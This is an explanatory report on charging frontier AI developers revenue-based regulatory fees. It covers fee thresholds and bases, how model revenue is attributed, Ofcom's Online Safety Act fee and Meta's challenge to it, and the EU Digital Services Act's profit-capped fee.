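# Revenue-based fees on AI firms and how to attribute revenue to frontier models

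## How revenue-based fees work and how frontier models earn money

A revenue-based regulatory fee is a compulsory payment that firms make to their regulator in proportion to their sales revenue. Telecommunications and financial regulators have long covered their costs this way, and the method is now used for AI and online services. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, sent its first invoices under the Online Safety Act in October 2026. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers of frontier models to share the cost of the state office that oversees them. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, and US state laws define it as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The developer is the firm that trained the model, not the many firms that resell it or build products on it.

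A tax pays for government in general, and a legislature can set it without considering what any one agency costs. A regulatory fee pays for one regulator's work, so that regulator's budget normally caps the total. If the regulator collects more than it spends and the treasury keeps the surplus, firms are paying something close to a tax. A fine punishes a breach, while a firm that has broken no rules still owes the fee every year. The two can be confused because Parliament also set the largest fines under the Online Safety Act as a percentage of revenue. Other charges are for a particular service, as when a drug company asks the US Food and Drug Administration to review a new medicine and pays towards the review. Supervision is continuous, and firms don't request it. Under a revenue-based fee, a large firm pays more than a small one even if the regulator spends most of the year on the small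 one.

### Threshold, fee base and tariff

A revenue-based fee needs a threshold, a tariff and a fee base. The threshold is the revenue level at which a firm becomes liable. The tariff is the percentage charged, and the fee base is the amount it applies to, such as a year's revenue from a defined activity.

A hypothetical regulator costs $6 million a year and supervises three firms. Firm A sells only AI and takes in $2 billion. Firm B takes in $40 billion, including $1 billion from AI. Firm C sells only AI and takes in $400 million. The regulator sets the threshold at $500 million of total revenue and charges the fee on AI revenue. Firm C is below the threshold, so it owes no fee. Firms A and B together have $3 billion of AI revenue, so a tariff of 0.2% raises the $6 million. The first row below shows the resulting bills, and each of the other rows changes one choice.

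| Rule | Tariff | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold $500m of total revenue, fee base AI revenue | 0.2% | $4.00m | $2.00m | nothing |
| Threshold lowered to $300m | 0.176% | $3.53m | $1.76m | $0.71m |
| Fee base changed to total revenue | 0.0143% | $0.29m | $5.71m | nothing |

The new fee base moves most of the cost from A to B, even though neither firm's sales have changed. The threshold matters most to firms close to it. If C's sales grew to $501 million under the original rule, its fee would jump from zero to about $860,000.

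The threshold and the fee base can use different definitions of revenue. In the first row, the threshold is based on all of a firm's sales and the fee base only on its AI sales, so B would be liable even if its AI sales were only $50 million. The actual thresholds in New York and California use the broader definition. Both states define a "large frontier developer" as one whose gross revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

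The hypothetical regulator calculated its fee rate from its costs. It could instead have fixed the rate at 0.2% in advance and kept whatever that raised. If A's sales then tripled within a year, which is plausible in this industry, the regulator would collect $14 million against costs of $6 million.

### How the money reaches a developer

The fee base is the hardest of these choices for AI, because a frontier model earns money in several ways and the developer does not always bill the customer.

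Subscriptions are the simplest case. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sells a programming assistant called Claude Code to individuals and companies. Its revenue had passed $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, according to an interviewee in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. When customers sign up on its website, Anthropic bills them directly. But someone who subscribes to an AI service inside an iPhone app may pay Apple, which takes a commission and passes on the rest.

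Software firms more often buy access by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word. Their programs send text to the model, and the model's developer charges for each token the model reads or writes. If a company connects its customer-service software to OpenAI's models through OpenAI's own programming interface, OpenAI bills the company.

The same company could buy the same tokens from a cloud provider. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude to their cloud customers, and nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through their marketplaces, according to its share prospectus (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The cloud provider bills the customer, sometimes with the model as one line among charges for storage and servers, and keeps a share of the payment. Anthropic counts the full price the customer paid as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its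 own share of certain partner sales.

Licensing puts the developer a step further from the model's users. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement under which Apple builds its own models, including those behind the Siri assistant, on Google's Gemini. Google bills Apple for this, while people who buy Apple's phones pay no separate charge for Gemini.

Google also uses Gemini in its own products. It places AI-written answers at the top of its search results and sells advertising around them, so the customer who pays is an advertiser, who may not care which model wrote the answers. Google also includes Gemini in Workspace, its office software, where a single subscription price covers Gemini, email and documents. OpenAI has also moved into advertising. It told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*,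 that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly".

Some uses of a model generate no revenue. Anthropic's engineers write software with Claude Code without being billed for it, though outside customers pay, and the computing power the engineers use appears in the accounts as a cost. A model that a firm kept only for its own research would add nothing to a revenue-based fee, however capable it was. The developer of an open model may also receive nothing when another firm downloads the model and runs it on its own machines. Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in December 2026.

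### Run-rate and recognised revenue

Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of the generative AI industry's revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates their combined revenue at $105 billion a year in August, compared with an outside estimate of about $175 billion for the whole industry in June, with double counting removed. Every other dedicated model developer, a group in which the paper includes the Chinese labs, the French firm Mistral and xAI before SpaceX bought it, had sales of less than $1 billion a year when last measured, in late 2025 or 2026. Some of those firms could therefore be above or below a $500 million threshold.

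Anthropic's latest annual revenue run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, and OpenAI's was roughly $50 billion at the end of November. A run rate is recent sales multiplied up to a yearly amount. Neither company has sold as much in any year as its run rate.

Anthropic has published how it calculates its revenue run rate. It multiplies usage fees from the past 28 days by 13 (364 days) and adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12, according to an amended prospectus described in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). OpenAI's method is less certain. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes it as income from active subscriptions plus a yearly projection of usage, but OpenAI declined to comment when Forlini asked. A run rate can be based on a quarter, a month or a single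 day, and the shorter the period, the more one good week can raise the result.

Recognised revenue is the figure in a firm's accounts. Accountants record a sale as the firm delivers the service, regardless of when the customer pays. If someone buys a $240 annual subscription on 1 December, $20 counts towards that calendar year and $220 towards the next.

Recognised revenue and annualised run rate roughly agree when a firm's sales are steady, but diverge when sales rise or fall. If a firm sells $1 million in January, $2 million in February and so on up to $12 million in December, it recognises $78 million for the year, while its December run rate is $144 million. If the monthly figures ran in reverse order, it would still recognise $78 million, but its December run rate would be $12 million.

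Anthropic looks like the first of those firms. It recognised $16.956 billion in revenue in the three months to September 2026, or about $67.8 billion annualised, which is some $13 billion below the October run rate. Timing seems to explain most of the gap. The run rate had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July and, by Ehsan's calculation, was about $71 billion at the end of September. The annualised figure falls between the two.

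A regulator that bases its fee on a completed year faces a much wider gap. Anthropic recognised about $33.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from about $2.6 billion in the same months of 2025. Its growth was also uneven, at 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. A fee based on the previous year's revenue would have treated Anthropic as about a thirteenth of its present size. If a firm's sales fall sharply, the same rule will charge it on the previous year's higher revenue. Recognised revenue is still a better starting point for a fee than run rate, because an auditor can check it against contracts and deliveries. Anthropic warns investors that nobody has independently verified its run rate.

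### Which developers report what

How much a regulator can learn from published accounts depends on the kind of company. Anthropic is a stand-alone firm that earns its money from its models. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*), so it now has to publish accounts regularly.

OpenAI is also a standalone company, but it remains private, and its figures tend to come from leaks. The $50 billion figure comes from anonymous sources who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*. Several outlets had reported $70 billion in September. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) attributes the difference to an attempt to count partner sales the way Anthropic does, for investors who wanted to compare the two companies.

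The other large American developers belong to groups that earn most of their money elsewhere. Google is part of Alphabet, and Meta relies mainly on advertising. In *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, Dubach (2026) estimates that listed companies earn between $15 billion and $25 billion a year in AI revenue that they do not disclose, including Google's cloud AI sales and Meta's AI revenue. Microsoft has given investors a figure for AI, but it combines Microsoft's own products with resold OpenAI models. Amazon reported $45.98 billion of cloud revenue for the third quarter of 2026 without saying how much came from Anthropic. xAI, which makes the Grok models, is now part of SpaceX, a rocket and satellite company that went public in June.

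### The attribution problem

Suppose an insurance company spends $100 on having a frontier model draft letters to its customers. It could get identical letters in four ways, but the model's revenue is harder to identify in some than in others. If the company buys Claude directly from Anthropic, the $100 appears as revenue in one set of accounts and clearly belongs to Anthropic. If it buys Claude through Amazon, Amazon and Anthropic both have a claim to the sale. If it buys letter-writing software from a third firm, that firm might pay Anthropic $30 for tokens and keep $70 for the rest of its product. The model's share is then $30, or more if the software would be worthless without it. If its staff use the Gemini assistant included in their office subscription, no invoice lists a separate price for the model.

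Attributing revenue means deciding how much of each payment comes from the model, which developer should be responsible for it, and, where a fee covers only frontier models, which of that developer's models generated it. Adding up the totals that companies announce does not solve this problem, because some revenue appears in more than one total. By Dubach's estimates for the spring of 2026, about $11 billion of Microsoft's $37 billion in yearly AI revenue was also counted in OpenAI's $25 billion, and about $7 billion of the $15 billion at Amazon's cloud business was also counted in Anthropic's $19 billion. The four totals add up to $96 billion, which counts about $18 billion twice and includes nothing for Gemini.

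## Charging a fee on worldwide revenue under the UK Online Safety Act

Ofcom's online safety fee is an existing example of a charge on only part of a firm's revenue. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to protect people in the UK from illegal content and to protect children from other harmful material. It covers services where users see one another's posts, such as social networks, as well as search engines and sites that publish pornography. Ofcom enforces the Act, and the larger providers pay for this work. Smaller providers must follow the same safety rules but pay no fee. The technology ministry (DSIT) reasoned in its *Guidance to the regulator about fees relating to the Online Safety Act* (2024) that companies earning revenue from online services should meet the cost of keeping users safe, at no net cost to taxpayers.

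### Which revenue counts

Parliament chose qualifying worldwide revenue (QWR) as the fee base but left Ofcom to define it. Ofcom consulted from October 2024 to January 2025 and published its decisions that June in *Online Safety* (2025), a policy statement on fees and penalties.

QWR is the revenue that arises "anywhere in the world" (law firm Wiggin, 2025) in connection with the relevant parts of the regulated services run by a company, known as the provider. The relevant parts are those where someone may come across other users' content, search results, or pornography that the provider itself publishes.

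Suppose a company earns £900 million from advertisements beside users' posts on its social network, £300 million from renting out its own films in a library on the same app, and £2 billion from its warehouses. Its QWR is £900 million, because nobody comes across users' posts in the film library or the warehouses. If customers instead paid one subscription for the network and the films, the company would have to apportion that revenue on a "just and reasonable" basis.

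Some revenue from outside the relevant parts counts too. Under Ofcom's instructions to fee payers, *Online safety fees* (2025), some or all of the money that a company would not have earned without the relevant parts belongs in QWR, even when an unregulated service brought it in. A company that sells posts from its social network to an AI developer as training data would have no posts to sell without the network, so at least some of that income seems to count.

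QWR excludes revenue from services with no links to the UK, because those services are not regulated. For example, two companies might each earn £50 million from UK users and £950 million from users elsewhere. If one runs a single global website, its QWR is £1 billion. If the other runs a separate service for each country, and only the British one has links to the UK, the company's QWR is £50 million and it owes no fee. Ofcom tells providers to consider carefully whether they run one service or several, and encourages those that treat some of their services as unregulated to explain why.

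The revenue figures come from the provider's ordinary accounts, which also determine whether a sale through a partner counts gross or net. A company that reports in dollars converts its revenue to pounds, normally at an average exchange rate for the year.

### From notification to invoice

A charging year runs from April to March, and each has a qualifying period, the earlier year whose revenue counts. For the first charging year, 2026/27, the qualifying period was calendar year 2024. A provider first compares its QWR for the qualifying period with the £250 million threshold. Ofcom had thought any threshold from £200 million to £500 million could be appropriate, according to SCL's *Ofcom publishes approach for setting fees and maximum penalties* (2025). In *Implementation of the Online Safety Act*, the technology secretary, Kendall (2025), accepted Ofcom's recommendation of £250 million because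 it would spare small services the burden of paying. She must by law keep the figure under review, and said she would review it after the first charging year.

A provider above the threshold is still exempt if its UK referable revenue, which is the revenue from UK users of the relevant parts, is below £10 million. Kendall agreed with Ofcom that the exemption would encourage companies to enter the UK market, since they could build up a business there before owing any fee. She also asked Ofcom to prioritise reviewing whether to exempt some low-risk kinds of service, such as vertical search services, which search within one field, like flights or hotels.

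A provider that passes both tests must notify Ofcom. The threshold took effect on 11 December 2025, and providers had until 11 April 2026 to send their first notifications, according to Ofcom's *Statement of Charging Principles* (2026). The notification must list every regulated service, including any that earned nothing, and give the provider's QWR with supporting evidence. A senior manager must declare that the evidence is accurate and complete. In later years, Ofcom asks existing payers for new figures. A payer whose QWR falls below the threshold must report this at least six months before the charging year begins, and must notify Ofcom again if it later becomes liable.

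Once Ofcom has checked the notifications, it calculates the tariff:

tariff = cost to be recovered ÷ total QWR of all liable providers

Each provider's fee is the tariff multiplied by its own QWR. If Ofcom needed £30 million and the liable providers had a combined QWR of £120 billion, the tariff would be 0.025%, and a provider with £2 billion would pay £500,000. The fees must add up to a fixed sum, so each provider's bill depends on what the others earn. If the others' combined QWR fell from £118 billion to £58 billion, the tariff would double to 0.05% and the same provider would pay £1 million, even though its own QWR had not changed.

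The Act let Ofcom consider more than revenue when setting fees. DSIT suggested factors such as the number of services a provider runs and its presence in the market. Ofcom decided to charge a single percentage of QWR. Two providers with the same QWR therefore pay the same fee, even if one has ten times as many UK users or runs a much riskier service.

Providers have 30 days to pay an invoice, and can spread a larger one over the rest of the financial year. Ofcom sent the first invoices in October 2026, 21 months after the end of the year they were based on. The delay should shorten a little now that the system is running. For 2027/28, which uses revenue from calendar 2025, Ofcom expects to publish the tariff in March 2027 and start sending invoices in April. Fees will still normally come two calendar years after the qualifying period, as the law firm Katten explains in *Paying the price of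 online safety*.

This lag matters little for an established social network, but even a one-year lag would badly understate the size of an AI firm growing as fast as Anthropic, and Ofcom's lag is a year longer. Suppose an AI company has QWR of £200 million in 2024, £2 billion in 2025 and £20 billion in 2026, while the tariff stays at 0.025%. It pays nothing for 2026/27, £500,000 for 2027/28 and £5 million for 2028/29. Other providers therefore pay for its supervision during 2026, even though its QWR that year is £20 billion.

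Under Part 6 of the Act, *Duties of providers of regulated services*, Ofcom's total fees should meet but not exceed the yearly cost of its online safety work, and they must be justifiable and proportionate to that work. Ofcom sets fees from a budget, so it will usually collect slightly too much or too little, and it carries the difference into the next year. If it collected £30 million and spent £28 million, it would recover £2 million less the following year. That year's payers would share the saving in proportion to their revenue in the new qualifying period, so a company that had since dropped below the threshold would not benefit.

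Fees will also have to cover what Ofcom spent preparing to enforce the Act. Ofcom met those costs by keeping some of the money it receives for licences to use radio spectrum. From 2027/28 it will recover this sum through additional fees, spread over several years. A company that was small or did not exist during the preparations could have to help pay for them.

### The first year's bills

Over 40 providers submitted notifications for 2026/27. Ofcom had to send some of them formal information requests because they had not fully described their services or had not shown how they calculated their QWR. It then set the tariff and invoiced every legal entity that had declared itself liable, about a month later than planned. It has also published an alphabetical list of those entities, as it promised in March 2026 (MLex, *UK finalizes online safety fees regime, confirms public list of paying platforms*,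 2026).

Ofcom told providers to expect a tariff of about 0.02% to 0.03% for planning purposes, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom closes initial online safety fees notification window*. At those rates, a provider with £1 billion of QWR would pay between £200,000 and £300,000. The table applies the same range to other hypothetical providers. The final percentage is in Ofcom's updated tariff tables for 2026/27.

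| QWR | UK referable revenue | Fee at 0.02% to 0.03% | Fee as a share of UK revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| £240m | £240m | nothing (below threshold) | none |
| £250m | £250m | £50,000 to £75,000 | 0.02% to 0.03% |
| £1bn | £100m | £200,000 to £300,000 | 0.2% to 0.3% |
| £5bn | £9m | nothing (exempt) | none |
| £5bn | £10m | £1m to £1.5m | 10% to 15% |

Crossing the £250 million threshold costs a provider at most £75,000. The £10 million exemption creates a much larger jump in fees. A global company whose UK revenue rises from £9 million to £10 million goes from owing nothing to owing at least as much as the extra £1 million, because the fee then applies to its worldwide revenue. The exemption was meant to help companies enter the UK, and it does so until their UK revenue reaches £10 million. But a company with very large sales abroad might do better to keep its UK revenue just below that threshold.

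At the indicated tariff, forty providers with exactly £250 million of QWR each would pay only £2 million to £3 million between them. For every £10 million that Ofcom recovers, the liable providers need a combined QWR of £33 billion to £50 billion. A regulator that spends tens of millions of pounds a year therefore relies on a few providers far above the threshold.

### Groups and maximum fines

The definition of QWR also determines the maximum fine that Ofcom can impose on a provider. The maximum is £18 million or 10% of QWR, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once QWR passes £180 million. A provider with £1 billion of QWR could be fined up to £100 million, between 333 and 500 times its yearly fee at the indicated tariff. A company that successfully argues for a lower QWR to reduce its fee also reduces the maximum fine it could face.

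Many providers belong to larger groups, but Ofcom invoices the fee to the legal entity that provides the service. That entity adds up the revenue connected with the relevant parts of all the regulated services it provides. Revenue from a parent company's unrelated business does not count. The New York and California thresholds, by contrast, include affiliates' revenue.

For fines, Ofcom can also hold other companies in the provider's group jointly and severally liable, so it can pursue any of them for the whole amount. The Act allows a different definition of QWR in these cases, and Ofcom settled one in its June 2025 decisions. The definition can greatly affect the maximum fine for a small provider in a large group. If the provider has £1 billion of QWR and other companies in its group have £20 billion, the maximum is £100 million based on the provider alone and £2.1 billion based on all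 of them.

### The dispute over worldwide revenue

Google objected to Ofcom's plans, arguing that fees for UK regulation should not be based on revenue from users in other countries. Meta has brought a judicial review over the same issue. In a judicial review, judges decide whether a public body acted within its legal powers, not whether its policy is good. Two judges began hearing the case on 13 October 2026, according to *Ruth Kennedy and Rupert Paines in Online Safety Act JR* (Hickie, 2026). A technology trade association and Epic Games intervened, as did 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights group that supports Ofcom.

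Meta contends that the Act doesn't allow Ofcom to define QWR so widely. Its lawyer, Monica Carss-Frisk, argued in court documents that Meta and similar companies could pay "the vast majority" of what Ofcom spends, even though many other services fall under the Act (Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta challenges Ofcom’s online safety fine maths in UK court*). Meta thinks fees and penalties should reflect the regulated services in the countries where they operate. It also objects to how Ofcom calculates fines when several of a group's services are jointly liable. Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula* reports that Meta told the court Ofcom had given itself the power to impose penalties of an "unprecedented level of magnitude".

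The Act's wording makes Meta's case harder. Parliament told Ofcom to base fees on qualifying worldwide revenue, and a definition limited to UK sales would give the word "worldwide" little effect. But Parliament also let Ofcom decide which worldwide revenue qualifies, so Ofcom could have chosen a narrower definition. Stanciuc reports that Alexandros Antoniou, a senior lecturer in media law, thinks Meta's broadest challenge would be hard to sustain.

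The choice of revenue base affects fees and fines very differently, whatever the Act permits. Suppose Ofcom needs £30 million from three providers. The first has £100 billion of worldwide revenue, including £5 billion from UK users. The second has £18 billion, including £2 billion from the UK, and the third has £2 billion, including £1 billion from the UK.

| Provider | Fee on worldwide revenue | Fee on UK revenue | Maximum fine on worldwide revenue | Maximum fine on UK revenue |
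|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100bn worldwide, £5bn UK | £25m | £18.75m | £10bn | £500m |
| £18bn worldwide, £2bn UK | £4.5m | £7.5m | £1.8bn | £200m |
| £2bn worldwide, £1bn UK | £0.5m | £3.75m | £200m | £100m |

If Ofcom switches to UK revenue, it still collects £30 million, because the tariff rises from 0.025% to 0.375% to offset the smaller base. The largest provider's fee falls by a quarter, and the other two providers pay the difference. The largest provider's maximum fine also falls, by 95%, but no other provider's maximum rises to compensate. A company in its position has much more to gain from the change in fines than from the change in fees.

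Ofcom replies that it "struck a careful balance" and that the rules set only the maximum fine, which it need not impose. That is a fair answer on fines, but not on fees, because the tariff applies automatically to all of a provider's QWR. 5Rights Foundation argues separately that Parliament wanted fines to be a strong deterrent. A maximum based on UK sales could be small compared with the worldwide profits of a company that decides to ignore the law, though Meta replies that Ofcom could still impose substantial penalties.

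For fees, the case for worldwide revenue depends more on who can afford to pay and what is easy to measure. A global company's accounts show its total revenue, while its UK revenue may depend on how it assigns advertising sales to countries. This advantage is partial, because a provider with a small UK business already has to work out its UK revenue to see if it qualifies for the exemption. A worldwide base also lowers the fee for firms such as the third one in the example, which do much of their business in the UK and would pay several times as much if the fee were based on UK revenue.

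Google's objection is strongest for a company with large sales abroad and little more than £10 million in UK revenue. Such a company could pay a tenth of its UK revenue or more, as in the earlier table, while a provider that sells only in the UK pays a few hundredths of one percent. Ofcom could reduce this gap and still base the fee on worldwide revenue, for instance by capping the fee at a share of each provider's UK revenue.

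Other countries may also charge fees on worldwide revenue. If twenty regulators recovered their costs this way, they would count the same sales twenty times, but each would still collect only what it spent. The industry would pay the same total as it would under fees on national revenue, but global companies would pay a larger share. Fines are not limited to a regulator's costs, so ten countries that each allowed fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue could together, in theory, take a company's whole revenue for a year.

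The High Court had not ruled on Meta's case by the start of November 2026, according to InternetUA's *Meta, TikTok та X програли суд проти британського регулятора* (2026), a Ukrainian article that cites Reuters. On 30 October the court had rejected a different challenge, by Meta, TikTok and X, to the amount of information Ofcom was demanding from them (CNA's *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against UK watchdog* (2026)). If Meta wins on the definition of QWR, Ofcom would have to collect new figures and recalculate every provider's bill, because the tariff depends on all providers' revenue.

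### Which AI chatbots the Act covers

Parliament passed the Act with social networks and search engines in mind, and the Act has no general category for AI. It covers a chatbot only if the chatbot does something the Act already regulates. Ofcom explained how this works in an open letter to online services in November 2024. A chatbot service counts as a user-to-user service if people can share the chatbot's output with other users or build chatbots for others to talk to. It counts as a search service if it can search more than one website or database. A tool that can generate pornography falls under the rules for pornography providers. The Act doesn't cover a chatbot that talks to one person at a time and does none of these things.

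The Grok chatbot shows how awkward the boundary can be. In January 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X after people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people and the images spread there. Because X is a user-to-user service, Ofcom could examine how it handled the images. Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app because of the way the Act applies to chatbots. It published another update on the case in October, *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026).

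The same boundaries decide which AI revenue enters the fee base. When Google shows answers written by Gemini above its search results, revenue from the advertising around them is search revenue and counts towards QWR. Revenue from selling Gemini by the token to a software company does not count, because the sale has no connection with a relevant part of any service that Google runs. If the software company uses those tokens to run a social app, the app's revenue may count towards the software company's QWR, since that company is the provider. Large developers such as Google and Meta can therefore owe the fee because they run search engines or social networks, without owing anything on the sale of their models.

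QWR is harder to determine for a developer that runs only a chatbot. Suppose it earns £2 billion from subscriptions to a chatbot that can search the web, and £3 billion from selling tokens to other firms. The token sales do not count towards QWR, but some of the subscription revenue does. How much is unclear, because subscribers also pay for help with writing and programming, which may involve no searching. If the developer attributes 10% of subscription revenue to search, its QWR is £200 million and it owes no fee. If it attributes 15%, its QWR is £300 million and it owes £60,000 to £90,000 at the indicated tariff, provided that at least £10 million of its QWR comes from UK users. Its maximum fine also rises from £20 million to £30 million.

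In February 2026 the government proposed to close the gap by amending a crime and policing bill then before Parliament. The amendment would require every AI chatbot provider to follow the Act's rules on illegal content, even if its chatbot only offers one-to-one conversations. These duties would not automatically bring in more fee revenue, because QWR depends on user content, search results and pornography, and a private conversation with a chatbot need not involve any of them. Unless the definition of relevant parts also changed, social networks and search engines could end up paying for Ofcom to supervise these chatbots.

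## Choosing between group turnover, service revenue and profit as the fee base

Ofcom has to work out which part of a company's revenue comes from the services it regulates, and for a chatbot developer the result can determine whether it pays a fee at all. Other fees and taxes use bases that avoid some of this work. An AI regulator could charge a share of a corporate group's total revenue, its profit or its AI revenue alone, or it could charge a fixed sum that rises with the group's size.

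### Whole-group turnover

A group's turnover, meaning its total sales revenue, is the easiest base to check. The parent company's consolidated accounts give one audited figure for the whole group's sales, excluding sales between its own companies. The regulator doesn't have to work out which sales involved AI, or how much of an office-software subscription pays for the AI assistant. Turnover figures still aren't fully comparable between firms, because Anthropic and OpenAI record partner sales differently.

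A drawback of using group turnover is that conglomerates pay for business unrelated to AI. Amazon had revenue of $514 billion in 2022, according to Bloomberg News' *Amazon, X will likely avoid bill for enforcing EU's content rules* (2023). At a tariff of 0.01%, it would have owed $51.4 million, mostly for selling goods and renting out servers. A stand-alone AI developer with $20 billion of revenue would owe $2 million at the same tariff.

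Under a fee on group turnover, a merger can change the fee an AI firm owes even if its AI sales stay the same. SpaceX, which bought xAI, had revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI financials leaked ahead of IPO*. The purchase alone would have raised xAI's fee base from its own sales of under $1 billion to nearly $19 billion, most of it from rockets and satellites.

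One argument for charging the whole group is that Google and Meta can train frontier models with advertising money, including models they never sell, and a fee on AI revenue would miss that work. But group turnover is a poor measure of how much frontier work a company does. A supermarket group with $200 billion in sales would pay far more than OpenAI even if it had trained only one frontier model.

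Group turnover works better as a threshold than as a fee base. New York and California use it this way and count affiliates' revenue. The regulator then needs to know only whether a group's turnover exceeds the threshold, which is obvious for most large groups.

### Profit and the EU's platform fee

Because profit is revenue minus costs, a fee linked to profit reflects what a firm can afford. The European Union uses profit to limit the supervisory fee under its Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on illegal and harmful online content. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and their providers pay for the supervision. It had designated 24 such services by December 2025.

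The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) sets out the calculation. The Commission estimates the next year's costs and divides them among the services by their average monthly users in the EU:

basic amount = estimated costs × (service's users × share of the year it was designated) ÷ (the same product added up for all services)

If a provider runs several services, the Commission adds their basic amounts together and caps the total at 0.05% of the provider's worldwide profit in the preceding financial year. If the provider has consolidated accounts, the cap uses the whole group's profit. The Commission divides any amount above the cap among providers that are still below theirs, again in proportion to users. If that pushes another provider over its cap, the Commission repeats the step until it has allocated all the costs.

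Suppose supervision costs €40 million and three providers each run one service for the full year.

| Provider | EU users | Worldwide profit | Share by users | Cap | Final fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200m | €80bn | €20m | €40m | €27.5m |
| B | 100m | €25bn | €10m | €12.5m | €12.5m |
| C | 100m | loss | €10m | nothing | nothing |

C made a loss, so A and B cover its €10 million fee. A covers €6.7 million and B covers €3.3 million, which would bring B's fee to €13.3 million. B's fee is capped at €12.5 million, so A also pays the remaining €0.8 million. A's fee ends up 37.5% higher than it would be based on its share of users alone.

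The Commission could have tried to measure each platform's profit separately. Experts it consulted advised against this because the profit of one service is hard to identify. A corporate group can divide shared costs, such as offices, servers and research, among its businesses in many ways. Using the group's total profit avoids that problem, but a loss in one business can cancel the fee on another. If a group earned €5 billion from a social network and lost €6 billion making cars, it would pay nothing towards supervising the network.

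The effects were large in 2023, the first charging year, when the Commission estimated its costs at €45.2 million. According to preliminary figures reported by Bloomberg News, Alphabet and Meta were together set to pay about €31 million of this, more than two-thirds. X and Amazon were set to pay nothing because they had made losses in 2022, although Amazon would have had one of the largest bills under a turnover base. Snap, the owner of Snapchat, confirmed that it would also pay nothing.

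Meta objected that loss-making companies pay nothing even if they need more supervision, "leaving others to pay a disproportionate amount of the total" (Cyprus Mail's *Meta challenges supervisory fee for EU online content rules* (2024)). Before the Commission adopted the rules, the technology trade association CCIA (2023) had asked it not to charge services for the amounts above other services' caps. The Commission replied that the Act itself required a profit cap and full recovery of costs. That answers the legal objection better than the practical one, which is that a company's losses don't reduce the cost of supervising it. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, its first fine under the Act, and opened an investigation into X's use of Grok the next month.

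The EU charges fees in advance based on estimated costs, and these estimates can be well off. It based its 2025 fees on a forecast of €58.2 million but spent €42.6 million, partly because it hired staff later than planned, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). It will deduct the surplus of about €15.7 million when it estimates its 2027 costs. For 2026 it charged €54.8 million, and every provider paid by the 31 December 2025 deadline.

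### The court cases over the EU fee

Meta and TikTok challenged their 2023 fees, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set them. The judgments concerned how the Commission had adopted its method for counting users.

Platforms count their own users in different ways, and some would not let others see their figures. The Commission therefore estimated user numbers itself, using data from two outside firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. It described the method in an annex to each provider's fee decision. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the numbers that platforms reported.

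In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court accepted that the Commission could use one method for everyone, because the fee depends on each service's users relative to the others' and the Commission had reason to doubt that the platforms' own counts were consistent. But the number of users is an essential part of the calculation, and the Act requires the Commission to set out the detailed method in a delegated act. A delegated act sets general rules, on which the Commission must consult national experts and to which the European Parliament and the member states' governments can object. An annex to individual bills goes through neither step. The 2023 regulation was a delegated act, but it only listed the permitted sources for user numbers.

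The court did not order refunds. It found no error in the obligation to pay, and worried that immediate repayment could leave the Commission without money for supervision. It therefore kept the annulled decisions in effect until the Commission replaces them, for at most 12 months after the judgment becomes final. TikTok had also challenged the rules on the profit cap and on moving unpaid amounts to other providers, but the court did not need to decide those points. *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* (Tar and Newman, 2025) notes that the judges also left open whether the outside data were fair.

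The Commission appealed in November 2025, so the judgments are not yet final and the 12-month period has not begun. It has kept charging the fee, which platforms continue to challenge in court. Eleven cases were pending by March 2026: the two appeals, three challenges to the 2024 fees and six to the 2025 fees. Amazon, whose 2023 fee was set at zero, brought one of the most recent cases. There was still no clear method for counting users in August 2026, according to *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* (Brandstätter, 2026).

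Attributing revenue would be as central to an AI fee as counting users is to the EU's fee. A regulator that leaves its attribution method to informal guidance could therefore lose in court even if the method is sensible, depending on what its statute requires.

### A profit cap for AI developers

Under the EU's formula, a fee charged in 2026 would use profits from 2025. OpenAI had revenue of about $13 billion that year and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI revenue surges to $13 bln but losses continue to mount*. Its net loss, which included a one-time accounting charge, was nearly $39 billion. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had a net loss of $4.94 billion. Both companies' fees would be capped at zero, so neither would pay anything.

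OpenAI would almost certainly pay nothing the following year either. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026), but its adjusted operating loss grew to $10.9 billion from $10.1 billion the quarter before. That loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. With share-based pay included, OpenAI's operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 was about $35 billion.

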